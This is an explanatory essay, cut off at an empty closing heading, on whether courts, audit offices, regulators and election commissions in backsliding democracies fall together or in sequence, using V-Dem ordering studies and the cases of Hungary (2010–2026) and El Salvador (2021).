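# Whether courts, regulators and auditors fall together in democratic backsliding

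## What it means for a court, regulator or auditor to fall

Democratic backsliding is the decline of a country's democratic institutions caused by its own government. In recent decades, the leaders responsible have often come to power by winning elections and then set about weakening the oversight bodies that could stop them. An oversight body is any institution that can check what the government does, such as a court, audit office, regulator, prosecutor, ombudsman or election commission. Political scientists broadly agree that these leaders target oversight bodies, but disagree about whether the bodies fall together, in a regular order, or unevenly, with some surviving for years after others have fallen.

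Whether courts, regulators and auditors fall together matters to anyone who relies on more than one of them. Suppose an AI system is asked to help enforce an emergency decree, and it asks a court, an audit office and an election commission to confirm that the request is legitimate. If a single government can take control of all three bodies, their three confirmations provide little more assurance than one.

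### Executive aggrandizement

In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) gave this kind of decline its usual name, executive aggrandizement. Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power "one by one" through a new law, a referendum, a constituent assembly, or sometimes a court or legislature that their supporters already control. The leader stays in office throughout, and the process is slower than a coup. For Bermeo, the defining feature is that each change is passed by a vote or decreed by a freely elected official, so the government can claim a democratic mandate for it.

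The older method was the executive coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution. Bermeo counts five of these in the 1990s, from Peru in 1992 to Haiti in 1999, and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Unlike an executive coup, aggrandizement often has no date, which makes it hard to say when a court or an auditor has "fallen". The legal scholar Khaitan, in *Executive aggrandizement in established democracies*, points out that small steps differ only in degree, so observers struggle to tell when a government has crossed a red line. A court of fifteen judges has not fallen if two are loyalists, but it probably has if eight are. Researchers have to choose a threshold, and their choice can shift the date of a fall by years.

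### What the bodies can do to a government

Courts have the strongest powers. A constitutional court can strike down a law or decree, and ordinary courts can order officials to act or to stop. A prosecutor can charge a minister with a crime. An election commission keeps the voter roll, applies the campaign rules and announces the result. A government that has lost an election can stay in office only if the commission doesn't announce the loss.

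A supreme audit institution, the national body that audits the government's spending, works mostly through publicity. Its staff read the accounts and report waste or theft, but parliament, prosecutors or voters have to act on what they find. Ombudsmen investigate citizens' complaints and usually recommend remedies, whereas courts can order them. Media, competition and banking regulators differ because they deal mainly with private firms. They check the government chiefly by refusing to let it direct their decisions. For example, an independent media regulator will not fine a critical television station just to please a minister.

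Khaitan argues that courts, auditors and commissions are attractive targets for governments because they are better placed than the legislature to hold the ruling party to account. Unlike the legislature, they are not already tied to the government through that party. Much of their independence depends on how far the opposition shares in appointing their members.

### Capture and bypass

Khaitan summarizes the methods governments use as packing such bodies or defanging them. A more detailed list is useful because different methods leave different evidence.

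| Method | Generic illustration |
|---|---|
| Packing | Parliament adds six seats to a nine-member court and the government fills them. |
| Dismissal | A minister removes the chief prosecutor in the middle of an investigation and names an ally. |
| Early end of terms | A new law lowers the retirement age, and a third of the judges leave at once. |
| Loss of jurisdiction | The court keeps its judges but may no longer review budget laws. |
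| Budget cuts | The audit office loses half its money and drops its largest audits. |
| Abolition | A law closes the ombudsman's office and sends complaints to a ministry. |
| Bypass | The government ignores a ruling, or keeps an audit report from the public. |

Packing, dismissal and the early end of terms are forms of capture, because they put new people in charge of a body and give the government control over an institution that should check it. Budget cuts are also a form of capture when fear of the next cut keeps auditors quiet. Bypass leaves the body independent but makes it matter less. A loss of jurisdiction is usually a form of bypass, since the judges can still rule freely on the cases they have left. Abolition fits neither label well, but if a successor body opens, the government often gets to appoint everyone in it, which has much the same result as capture.

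An outsider who brings a question to a captured court gets the government's answer, but a bypassed court may still give an honest one, even if nobody in the government acts on it.

### How V-Dem turns judgments into scores

Much of the statistical evidence comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg. Nobody can observe judicial independence directly, so V-Dem asks experts on each country to rate it for each year, along with hundreds of other features of the country's politics. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), the project aims for at least five experts on every question for every country and year, at least three of them nationals or permanent residents. Each expert typically picks a category on a short scale, often 0 to 4, and states how confident they are in the choice.

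One expert's "seldom" may be another's "about half of the time". To measure each expert's strictness, V-Dem asks many of them to rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases, and asks some to rate a second country as well. A statistical model then estimates each expert's strictness and reliability together with the country's position on a continuous scale. Testing specialists developed this type of model to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. V-Dem reports a best estimate with a 68 percent uncertainty interval, which has about a two in three chance of containing the true value if the model is right. The interval is wider when the experts disagree or when there are few of them.

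V-Dem's yearly figure can misdate a fall because it is an average weighted by days. If a court dropped from 3 to 0 on December 1, the average for that year would still be about 2.7, and nearly all of the fall would appear in the next year's data. V-Dem also asks about courts, legislatures and elections in separate surveys, which go to partly different experts, so a one-year gap between the fall of a court and the fall of an auditor could come from the two panels' different scoring habits. Institutions can also appear to fall together when they did not, because an expert who watches a government pack the constitutional court may mark down everything else that year, even if nothing has happened to it.

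Records of events offer a partial cross-check. Democratic Erosion's *DEED ACE Codebook* (2025) describes one such dataset, which lists reduced judicial independence and reduced legislative oversight separately. Each event has a date, but someone still has to judge how much damage it did.

V-Dem researchers call a substantial and sustained decline in the electoral democracy index an autocratization episode. The index runs from 0 to 1 and has five components: elected officials, suffrage, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Half of the score is a weighted average of the five and half is their product, so one bad component lowers the whole score. A country with 0.9 on every component has an index of about 0.74. If clean elections alone fall to 0.5, the index drops to about 0.56. Under the usual rule, an episode begins with a fall of at least 0.01 in a year and counts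 only if the total fall reaches 0.1, so this country would qualify. The episode ends when the index recovers or stays level for several years.

That index does not cover courts or audit offices, so a government could pack its constitutional court without starting an episode, as long as the scores for elections, the press and associations did not fall. But the index's clean elections component does include the autonomy of election commissions, according to V-Dem's (2026) list of indices and indicators. A study limited to episodes can therefore miss the early capture of a court, and it counts the capture of an election commission as part of the decline that defines the episode.

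### Three kinds of accountability and the indicators behind them

Scholars sort the checks on a government by who does the checking. Voters provide vertical accountability through elections. Other state bodies, including the legislature, courts, auditors and prosecutors, provide horizontal accountability. The media and civil society provide diagonal accountability by informing voters and putting pressure on the state bodies. Anna Lührmann, Kyle Marquardt and Valeriya Mechkova built V-Dem's indices of all three in *Constraining Governments*.

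Attacks cut across these categories. *Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024) paired five democracies that survived executive aggrandizement with similar ones that did not, and found that leaders often used shared tactics against the media, civil society and the judiciary. Election commissions are also hard to classify. Khaitan lists them among the horizontal bodies, with the auditor general and the chief public prosecutor, while V-Dem puts them in its vertical index. A finding that horizontal accountability declines before vertical accountability may therefore partly mean that courts decline before election commissions.

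Five sets of ratings matter most here.

| Indicator | What the experts judge | V-Dem index |
|---|---|---|
| High court independence | How often the court simply adopts the government's position in cases the government cares about | Horizontal |
| Lower court independence | The same, for judges below the high court | Horizontal |
| Compliance with courts | How often the government obeys important rulings it dislikes (separate ratings for the high court and for other courts) | Horizontal |
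| Executive oversight | How likely bodies such as auditors, prosecutors or ombudsmen are to investigate officials and find against them | Horizontal |
| Election commission autonomy | How free the body that runs elections is from the government | Vertical |

For courts, a falling independence rating points to capture, while a falling compliance rating with steady independence points to bypass. *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) also includes yearly questions about politically motivated court packing and arbitrary purges of judges, so the data often show how the capture happened. But a court that sides with the government may still be independent if it is following its own reading of the law, so the experts have to judge how sincere the judges are. Captured courts also seldom rule against the government, which leaves few adverse rulings on which to rate compliance.

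The measure for audit offices is rougher. The executive oversight question asks experts to suppose that officials had acted unconstitutionally, illegally or unethically, and to rate how likely it is that an institution "other than the legislature, such as a comptroller general, general prosecutor, or ombudsman" would investigate them and issue an unfavorable finding. Answers range from "extremely unlikely" to "certain or nearly certain". Some V-Dem publications loosely describe this as oversight "by the legislature", although the question excludes the legislature. The mistake probably arose because the question belongs to the survey on legislatures and the indicator feeds an index of legislative constraints on the executive.

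A single rating thus pools auditors, prosecutors and ombudsmen, so it cannot show which of them a government captured first. It may also register a fall late. An expert who reads the question literally can give a high score as long as one body would still act, so an independent ombudsman could keep the score up after the government had captured the prosecutor and the auditor. The rating also barely reflects bypass, since an auditor who issues a damning report earns a good rating even if the government ignores the report.

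The data on regulators are worse, because none of V-Dem's expert-coded indicators covers them as a class. The closest one measures how rigorous and impartial public administration is as a whole. Claims about when regulators fall therefore have to rest mainly on the histories of particular countries.

### Order, spacing and dependence

People who say that oversight bodies fall "together" may be referring to the order in which they fall, the amount of time between the falls, or whether one fall makes the next more likely.

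V-Dem researchers have reported a typical order in which oversight bodies fall, but an order doesn't show how much time passes between one fall and the next. If the audit office fell before the constitutional court in each of ten countries, the order would be the same whether the gap was three months or nine years, though anyone relying on both bodies would much prefer nine years. In ten other countries, the court might fall first in half and the auditor first in the other half, always within a year of each other. Those bodies would fall together even though they had no common order.

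Bermeo writes that leaders weaken checks "one by one", while Khaitan writes that the assaults typically come "simultaneously on multiple fronts". These definitions are mostly compatible, because separate legal acts can overlap in time. Khaitan adds that a series of small steps need not be slow, since a government can take many of them in one term.

The falls of two institutions are dependent if knowing that one has fallen changes the probability that the other falls. Suppose governments of a certain kind capture the audit office in 20 percent of cases overall, but in 60 percent of the cases where they have already captured the court. One possible reason is that the first capture helps with the second, as when a packed court upholds the law that lets the government replace the auditor general. IGCC, a research institute of the University of California, has published an account of backsliding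 along these lines, as a series of small bites, "each one providing the basis for the next". The other possible reason is a shared cause. A party with a two-thirds majority may be able to capture the court and the audit office separately, without needing either to get the other. In both cases, someone who relies on the two bodies is more likely to lose them together, but the remedies differ, because protecting the court helps the auditor only if the court's fall would have made the auditor easier to capture.

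V-Dem's published statistics give a crude first measure of how closely the bodies' ratings move together. The project combines 16 indicators into an index of rule through personal favors and unchecked presidents. High court independence shares about 54 percent of its variation with the rest of that index, executive oversight about 48 percent and election commission autonomy about 34 percent. The overlap is considerable, but the figures mix all countries and years, and some of it must come from settled democracies tending to score well on everything and dictatorships badly. Finding out what happens after a government starts on its first target requires following individual countries over time.

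## The view that they fall together: Hungary and El Salvador

The best evidence that oversight bodies fall together comes from countries where one party could rewrite the rules for all of them. In *How Democracies Die* (2018), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt group judges, prosecutors and regulators together as referees whom a leader must capture. The comparison implies that a leader gains little from controlling one of them if the others can still enforce the rules.

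The legal scholar and sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele reaches a similar view in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), which describes elected leaders who use their mandates and formally valid laws to dismantle the constitutions they inherited. Scheppele's first warning sign is a "concerted and sustained attack on institutions whose job it is to check" the leader. The archetypal case, for Scheppele, is Hungary under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026. After Orbán's party, Fidesz, took over the constitutional court, Scheppele writes, "soon all other independent institutions were filled with party loyalists".

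This result could come about in two ways, through appointments or through one body's power to undo what a government has done to another.

### One majority behind every appointment

In many countries, the same legislature elects the heads of oversight bodies, sets their budgets and writes the laws that define their powers, even though the bodies have their own staff and statutes and their heads often serve long, staggered terms. Haggard and Kaufman argue in *Backsliding* that control of the legislature is therefore the crucial step. A captive legislature stops overseeing the government, rewrites the laws on the judiciary and approves the leader's appointments. In their view, such control appears necessary for concentrating power, but not sufficient.

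An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the next election gives a party both the majority and the will to capture oversight bodies. Such a party captures any given body 90 percent of the time, any other government does so 2 percent of the time, and the election result is the only link between the captures. The court and the audit office then each have about an 11 percent chance of falling. Both fall about 8 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent if their fates were independent. Once the court has fallen, the audit office's risk rises from 11 percent to 75 percent.

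Rules that require a two-thirds vote for appointments are meant to force the government to bargain with the opposition over each one. Once a single party holds two-thirds of the seats, every body covered by such a rule loses that protection at the same time.

Orbán's time in office offers a rough comparison of governing with and without a two-thirds majority. He first governed from 1998 to 2002, at the head of a coalition. Scheppele notes that autocratic tendencies were visible even then, but that the other coalition parties did not support his more radical initiatives. He faced much the same constitution when he returned with a two-thirds majority, and the wholesale takeover came only then. His aims may also have hardened during eight years in opposition, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the majority.

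### What a free court can undo

Under the second mechanism, a leader who wants to control one body has a reason to capture others too, because those left independent may undo the first capture. If a government dismisses the head of the audit office through a new law, for example, an independent constitutional court can annul the law and reinstate the auditor. Similarly, if a minister threatens judges, an independent prosecutor can investigate the minister.

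According to Scheppele, some of these leaders begin by disabling the constitutional court partly because it could annul their actions. Auditors can do less to protect courts, since they can publicize an attack on a court but cannot reverse it. A leader therefore has more reason to capture the court in order to control the auditor than the reverse.

A party that can amend the constitution needs this protection less. If the court strikes down a law, the party can write the same rule into the constitution. Scheppele describes leaders doing this to make "what was once unconstitutional into something constitutional". In Hungary, the shared majority therefore probably explains more than the threat of repair does. However, amending the constitution after every defeat is conspicuous, and a friendly court makes it unnecessary.

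The mechanisms also lead to different predictions about a body whose members the majority does not appoint. Such a body should survive if shared appointments are the cause, but if the cause is repair, the government should attack it too or find a way to ignore it.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2013

In 2010 Fidesz won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats. That was enough to amend the constitution, which took a single two-thirds vote in Hungary's one-chamber parliament. Fidesz used that power to replace the constitution and pass thousands of pages of new laws during Orbán's 2010–2014 term. According to Scheppele, it used the early laws to attack the independence of the judiciary, the media, the prosecutor's office, the tax authority and the election commission. Between 2010 and 2013 it also targeted the State Audit Office, the Media Council, the Fiscal Council, the data protection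 commissioner and the central bank.

Capturing a single institution can take many separate changes, as it did with Hungary's Constitutional Court. In its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026), the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organization in Budapest, sets out the safeguards that Fidesz removed. The Fundamental Law is the constitution that Fidesz adopted in 2011.

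| Earlier safeguard | What Fidesz changed | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Government and opposition had parity in nominating judges | The majority could nominate judges alone | Capture |
| The judges elected their own president | Parliament elected the president | Capture |
| Judges retired at 70 | The age limit disappeared, so loyal judges could stay longer | Capture |
| The court could review laws on public finances | The constitution restricted that review | Bypass |

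The two rules on the court's president and the retirement age lasted until 2012. Fidesz also added seats to the court and filled them. At the same time, it let individuals complain to the court about violations of their rights, which was likely to bring many new cases. Scheppele points out that critics therefore could not tell whether the government was packing the court or giving it the judges it needed.

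The government lowered the retirement age for judges on the ordinary courts. The change looked neutral because it applied to every judge, but the most senior judges held the leading positions, and their early retirement opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. The government could then shape the lower courts through their presidents, without replacing most of the judges.

Orbán also lengthened the terms of many new officials so that they would stay in office longer than an ordinary government. Long terms that begin under one majority affect the timing of later falls, because they leave the next government with a full set of its opponent's appointees.

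Hungary's oversight bodies fell together in the sense that one majority took control of them within a single parliamentary term, though not all at once. That is quick for institutions whose heads often serve nine or twelve years. Scheppele writes that the Constitutional Court was one of the first targets but "took three years to capture". The essay does not date each of the other steps, so it shows the timing only to within years, not months. A person who relied on the Constitutional Court could still have found some independent judges there well into that term, although the court had already begun to lose powers.

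### El Salvador on May 1, 2021

El Salvador comes much closer than Hungary to a simultaneous fall. On May 1, 2021, its legislative assembly removed constitutional judges and the attorney general in one sitting. Outside observers had only hours in which one body might have raised the alarm about another, compared with months or years in Hungary.

Both mechanisms fit the event. One assembly had the votes to remove both the constitutional judges and the attorney general, as the shared-majority account predicts. Removing both also prevented repair, since judges who kept their seats could have ruled on the attorney general's dismissal. Because both removals happened in a single sitting, we cannot tell which consideration mattered more to the people who voted.

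The El Salvador case concerns only courts and prosecutors. A leader has less reason to hurry to capture an auditor who can only publish a report. The case shows that courts and prosecutors can be captured together in a day, but not that auditors and regulators usually fall at the same time.

### The Hungarian evidence against a complete collapse

In 2025 Hungary's State Audit Office published findings on the central bank's foundations. This is some evidence that not every Hungarian body simply obeyed the government after 2013, since an office under complete control would have had little reason to investigate another institution that the same majority had filled. But the audit does not prove that the office was independent. A government may let an auditor pursue an official who has lost its favor, or an auditor may see that a scandal is coming out anyway and prefer to be on record. The findings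 are best read as a sign that capture comes in degrees.

European courts are a clearer exception. The Hungarian parliament does not appoint a majority of their judges and cannot change their jurisdiction alone, so they stayed outside Fidesz's reach, as the shared-majority account predicts. Their effect inside Hungary was more limited. *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026) notes that international courts had found some provisions of the Fundamental Law incompatible with human rights standards, but that these provisions were still in force in the summer of 2026. The government had bypassed the courts, leaving the judges independent but not changing the text. The European Union had more leverage because it had frozen funds over the rule of law, and the next government acted quickly partly to gain access to them.

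A dispute over Hungary's Integrity Authority, an anti-corruption body, suggests another way the fates of these bodies can be linked. In June 2026 prosecutors charged its president, Ferenc Biró, with offenses including abuse of office and forging an official document. Under Hungarian law such charges bar a person from the post. The president of the State Audit Office, László Windisch, then asked a Budapest court to end Biró's appointment, as Népszava's *Windisch László kezdeményezte Biró Ferenc leváltását* (2026) reported. Biró called the case trumped up and refused to resign. If he was right, two bodies led by Orbán-era appointees were acting against a third, though they were doing their jobs if the charges were sound. Either way, a government that controlled the prosecutor's office could use such charges to unseat the head of another body without changing any law.

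### The 2026 election and Orbán's appointees

Hungary has since provided a second test of the shared-majority mechanism, with a different party in power. On April 12, 2026, Péter Magyar's center-right Tisza party defeated Fidesz. According to ConstitutionNet's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*, Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats with 53 percent of the vote. Fidesz won the same share of the vote in 2010 but slightly fewer of the seats, 68 percent against Tisza's 71. Fidesz's own electoral reforms helped to produce Tisza's large majority. PACE, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, found that successive reforms had turned Fidesz's victories into two-thirds majorities in every election since 2014. Under the same system, Tisza won enough seats to remove Fidesz's appointees.

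Tisza used that power mainly through the Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The Tisza government takes office |
| July 13 | Parliament passes the Seventeenth Amendment |
| July 18 | President Tamás Sulyok announces that he has signed it, which ends his own term |
| July 22 | Chief prosecutor Gábor Bálint Nagy resigns |
| September 1 | Four of the 15 constitutional judges, including the court's president, lose their seats |
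| November 3 | Péter Fejes becomes chief prosecutor |

The amendment passed by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). By then the government had also closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's opponents saw as a tool for intimidating critics, and suspended the public broadcaster's news service. Nagy's resignation was formally voluntary, but Euronews' *Hungary prosecutor resigns under pressure in political win for Magyar* (2026) said it came under pressure. The Straits Times' *Hungary's governing party backs nominee for chief prosecutor* (2026) reported that the head of the media authority had also left by early November.

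The country's president, its chief prosecutor and the president of its Constitutional Court thus all left office within about seven weeks. Fidesz had needed about three years to capture the court alone. Tisza moved faster partly because it ended several terms with one amendment, while Fidesz changed the court's membership in stages.

After the change of government, one captured body also protected the holder of another office. Hungary's president can send bills to the Constitutional Court for review, so an Orbán-era president and an Orbán-era court could together have obstructed Tisza's program. Presidents are normally removed by impeachment, but the Constitutional Court decides such cases. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee considered it understandable that Tisza avoided impeachment, because nobody could rely on that court to judge the matter independently. The majority got around this by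 amending the constitution.

#### Whether this is repair or another capture

Fidesz called the amendment an "unprecedented" assault on the democratic order. Sulyok, a former constitutional judge, signed it on the ground that it followed the letter of the law, but warned that removing officials in this way "sets a negative precedent", according to The Straits Times' *Hungary's Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office* (2026). The objection has some force because Tisza, like Fidesz before it, used a two-thirds majority and formally valid law to end the terms of officials who could have stood in its way.

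The Hungarian Helsinki Committee replies that fixed terms exist to protect the independence of institutions that check the government. If an official has helped dismantle those checks, protecting the official no longer serves that purpose. The Committee accepts early removal on conditions drawn from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The government must give clear public reasons, consult widely, avoid disproportionate harm to the people it removes and choose their successors through a procedure that guarantees independence.

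By those standards Tisza's record is mixed. The public had five days to comment on the draft, and the official justification for removing the head of state was little more than a reference to lost public trust. The draft also provided for abolishing independent regulatory bodies, a step the Committee said did nothing to remedy the damage to the rule of law. But the amendment restored the Constitutional Court's power to review financial laws and let the judges choose their own president again. That Tisza started by strengthening the court suggests it did not intend to capture it.

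Appointments are the harder test. The chief prosecutor serves nine years and needs a two-thirds vote in parliament, which Tisza can supply alone, so the opposition has no say in who holds the post. Tisza rejected the first nominee of the new president, András Baka, before backing Fejes, a retired career prosecutor. Euronews' *Hungary appoints new prosecutor for anti-graft drive after Orbán fall* (2026) reports that critics accused the service under Orbán of shielding the prime minister's inner circle. Under the new government, two of Orbán's former ministers and the former central bank governor György Matolcsy are under arrest over corruption allegations. It is still unknown whether Fejes would pursue a Tisza minister as readily.

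#### The officials who stayed

Tisza's majority had the power to replace everyone, but 11 of the 15 constitutional judges kept their seats. The Committee wanted parliament to end the term of every judge whom Fidesz had elected without meaningful opposition involvement, because that test would not depend on anyone's opinion of a judge's rulings. Tisza preferred the age limit, which removed fewer judges and kept the court working.

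The president of the Kúria, Hungary's highest ordinary court, also kept his post under the amendment. Fazekas and colleagues argue that parliament could have justified removing him, because Fidesz had changed the law to fit him and ignored the judiciary's clear opposition. Instead, the amendment lets judges start a recall. The detailed rules had not appeared by August, but political statements suggested that two-thirds of the judges voting would have to support a recall before parliament could act. The Committee feared that judges would hesitate to sign, since a failed attempt would leave them working under the person they had tried to remove.

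The audit office held out longest in public. Orbán's majority had elected its president, Windisch, in 2022 for twelve years, and Magyar demanded his resignation on election night. Népszava's *Windisch László* (2026) reported in late July that Windisch had said resigning would not be a good decision. When the government announced a review of the office's work that month, the office replied that it was not subordinate to the government and that the government had no right to review it, according to HVG's *Magyar Péterék felülvizsgálnák az Állami Számvevőszék működését* (2026). Szántó's *Visszautasította Magyar Péter vádjait az ÁSZ elnöke* (2026) reported that in early October Windisch appealed to President Baka, arguing that the pressure was damaging checks and balances. A legal commentator quoted in Mucsi's *A Vidéki prókátor figyelmeztetett, nem lesz egyszerű eltávolítani az Állami Számvevőszék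 elnökét* (2026) thought that removing Windisch would be possible but not simple.

Windisch lasted into October, which fits the idea that governments deal first with the offices that can block them. Sulyok could delay laws and the Constitutional Court could annul them, while the State Audit Office could do neither. Windisch's survival also shows the limit of the shared-majority mechanism. An election can make every oversight body vulnerable on the same day, but the winning party still chooses which ones to take over and in what order.

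## The view that they fall in a regular order

El Salvador's assembly removed constitutional judges and the attorney general on the same day, whereas Fidesz took three years to capture Hungary's Constitutional Court. Governments that move at different speeds could still follow the same order, and if most did, the fall of one oversight body would be a warning about the next. V-Dem researchers have looked for such an order in more than a century of data. In their most detailed study, checks by other state bodies decline first, the media and civil society next, and elections last. Other V-Dem publications put the media and civil society first.

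### The V-Dem ordering study

Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, examined 69 completed autocratization episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021, leaving out 12 that were still under way. The country became an autocracy in 62 of the 69 episodes and remained a democracy in seven. The 69 include episodes in Hungary, Turkey, Venezuela and El Salvador, but not Poland's recent decline, because it had not ended.

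Some of the 69 episodes have little to do with executive aggrandizement. Six are German occupations during the two world wars, two of them in Belgium and one each in Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway. Others are military coups, such as Chile's in 1973. An occupying army can replace a whole government in weeks, so these cases are weak evidence of which body an elected leader would attack first. The 39 episodes that began in 1994 or later are more relevant. They belong to what V-Dem researchers call the third wave of autocratization, in which elected governments typically weaken institutions step by step.

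For each episode, Sato and colleagues followed 31 V-Dem indicators, of which seven measure horizontal accountability, 13 diagonal and 11 vertical. They expected diagonal accountability to decline first, based on the political scientist Juan Linz's 1978 argument that democratic breakdown tends to start with violent anti-democratic movements. In his account, a frightened government restricts civil liberties and the press, then concentrates power in the executive, and elections become meaningless only at the end. For the third wave, however, the researchers expected horizontal accountability to decline first, because leaders hostile to pluralism now tend to win office without facing repression beforehand and can then begin to weaken the legislature and the courts.

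### How pairwise domination analysis works

Sato and colleagues used pairwise domination analysis, a method that social scientists adapted from evolutionary biology. Edgell, Boese and colleagues (2021) had applied it in *The Institutional Order of Liberalization* to 371 episodes in which autocracies became freer. They reasoned that when all indicators are rising, one that is usually higher than another probably rose earlier. Sato and colleagues reasoned that when all indicators are falling, the one that is usually higher probably fell later.

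An invented country with three indicators and four years of data illustrates the steps. Each indicator runs from 0 to 4, and higher scores are more democratic.

| Year | Executive oversight | Media freedom | Election commission autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The next step is to compare the indicators two at a time. One indicator "dominates" another if it is higher in more than half of the observations.

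| Comparison | Years in which the first is higher | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media freedom with executive oversight | 2, 3 and 4 | 75% | Media freedom dominates |
| Election commission with executive oversight | 2, 3 and 4 | 75% | Election commission dominates |
| Election commission with media freedom | 3 and 4 | 50% | Neither dominates |

Each indicator's score is the number of indicators that dominate it minus the number it dominates. Two indicators dominate executive oversight and it dominates none, so it scores 2. Media freedom and election commission autonomy each dominate one indicator and none dominates them, so both score −1. The method puts executive oversight first and ties the other two, even though media freedom clearly started to fall a year before election commission autonomy. They tie because an indicator must lead in more than half of the observations to dominate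 another, and exactly half is not enough.

Edgell and colleagues chose the 50 percent threshold to find the most common path. They noted that ties are frequent. When one indicator is above another in more than half of observations, the reverse is rarely true in more than 20 percent.

The 31 indicators form 465 pairs, and an indicator's score can run from −30 (last to decline) to 30 (first). When no indicator changed over consecutive years, Sato and colleagues merged those years into a single observation, which they call a state. This reduced 258 country-years to 204 states. They pooled the states from all the episodes in a group before comparing indicators. Because episodes have only about three states on average, there are few chances to observe one institution falling after another within the same country.

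### State checks first, elections last

Horizontal accountability had the highest average score across the 69 episodes, followed by diagonal and then vertical accountability. In the 62 episodes that ended in breakdown, the averages work out at about 14 for horizontal, 3 for diagonal and −12 for vertical. The result contradicted the study's main hypothesis about what weakens first, but confirmed that elections weaken last.

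The averages conceal a good deal of overlap, as the scores of individual indicators show.

| Indicator | Type of accountability | Score, episodes from 1994 | Score, earlier episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment of journalists | Diagonal | 22 | 24 |
| Executive oversight | Horizontal | 20 | 24 |
| Legislative investigation of the government | Horizontal | 20 | 17 |
| High court independence | Horizontal | 18 | 5 |
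| Lower court independence | Horizontal | 16 | 4 |
| Government censorship of the media | Diagonal | 15 | 19 |
| Compliance with the high court | Horizontal | 7 | 4 |
| Election commission autonomy | Vertical | 3 | 3 |
| Repression of civil society | Diagonal | −5 | 3 |
| Free and fair elections | Vertical | −6 | −17 |
| Suffrage | Vertical | −23 | −23 |

Executive oversight, V-Dem's pooled rating of auditors, prosecutors and ombudsmen, is among the earliest indicators to fall in both periods. But harassment of journalists has the highest score since 1994. State checks therefore fall first on average, though some attacks on the press come at least as early.

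Election commission autonomy scores 3 and ranks near the middle of the 31 indicators. It falls well after the courts but well before most other aspects of elections. V-Dem counts the commission as part of vertical accountability, so the averages alone could wrongly suggest that election commissions last about as long as the right to vote.

High court independence changed the most among the oversight bodies. Its score rose from 5 in the earlier episodes to 18 in the third wave, and lower court independence rose from 4 to 16. Compliance with the high court rose only from 4 to 7. This gap suggests that recent governments have usually captured courts before openly defying them, although a government that has captured a court also has few rulings to defy.

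Sato and colleagues attribute the change to how leaders now come to power. In earlier waves, the struggle often took place in the streets before it reached the courts, whereas a party that wins an election can begin with the judges. This is plausible, but the earlier group includes invasions and coups, which could also explain the change. If every institution collapsed within a year, the data would show little about the order in which they fell, and a low score for courts in those years would not mean that anyone had left them until later.

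#### The 2025 revision

*How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the study, used 63 episodes from 1900 to 2022. The sample was smaller than before, although the period was a year longer. This may be because V-Dem recalculates its scores annually, which can change an episode's dates or remove it from the list. Overall, horizontal accountability still declined first and vertical accountability last. The revised study again found that the media and civil society tend to decline later in the sequence during the third wave than they did before it.

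The revision shows that the result does not depend on a few borderline episodes. But the revision is not an independent test, because it uses the same method and largely the same history.

### Breakdown and survival

Democracies that broke down followed mostly the same order as democracies that survived, which makes the order less useful as a warning. Sato and colleagues calculated each indicator's score separately for the two groups and fitted a line through the 31 pairs of scores. The coefficient was 0.88, so an indicator that scored ten points higher than another in the breakdown cases tended to score about nine points higher in the survival cases. The adjusted R-squared was 0.79, so the breakdown scores account for roughly four-fifths of the variation in the survival scores.

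The researchers then looked at the residuals, the gaps between each indicator's actual survival score and the one the line predicts. Executive oversight scored 23 in the breakdown cases, for which the line predicts a survival score of about 20. Its actual survival score was 9, a residual of −11.35. The legislature's ability to investigate the government had a residual of −7.70 and election commission autonomy had one of −7.42. All three therefore tended to decline earlier where democracy broke down, and Sato and colleagues suggest that early losses in these areas may be warning signs.

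The case for a warning sign is weak because there are only seven survivors: Ecuador, France, India, Lesotho, Moldova, North Macedonia and South Korea. The episodes in France (1965) and North Macedonia (2000) each began and ended within a single year. One unusual country could shift the survivors' scores considerably but would have little effect among the 62 breakdowns.

The residuals also change when the researchers keep every country-year instead of merging the years without change, or when they raise the threshold for domination from half to two-thirds.

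| Indicator | Main analysis | Every country-year | Two-thirds threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive oversight | −11.35 | −8.40 | −6.81 |
| Legislative investigation | −7.70 | −7.51 | −4.05 |
| Election commission autonomy | −7.42 | −2.43 | −4.68 |
| Freedom of discussion for men | −17.12 | −17.11 | −14.92 |
| Freedom of discussion for women | −3.00 | −17.00 | −4.76 |

Executive oversight keeps a sizable negative residual throughout. (The stricter threshold shrinks all the scores, so the residuals in the last column are smaller.) The result for election commissions nearly disappears when every year is included. The residuals for freedom of discussion help show how much noise there is. In the main analysis, men's freedom to discuss politics has a much larger residual than women's, and there is no obvious reason why surviving democracies would have protected men's speech so much longer.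 The difference disappears when every country-year is included. A residual of seven points is weak evidence if a technical choice can move one by 14.

Sato and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the overall similarity between the two groups. The order may hardly affect whether a democracy survives, with outside factors such as the economy mattering more, or small differences in the order may have large effects. Seven survivors are too few to decide between these explanations. The three main findings of the 2025 revision include the similarity but not the warning signs.

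### What the scores leave out

#### The time between falls

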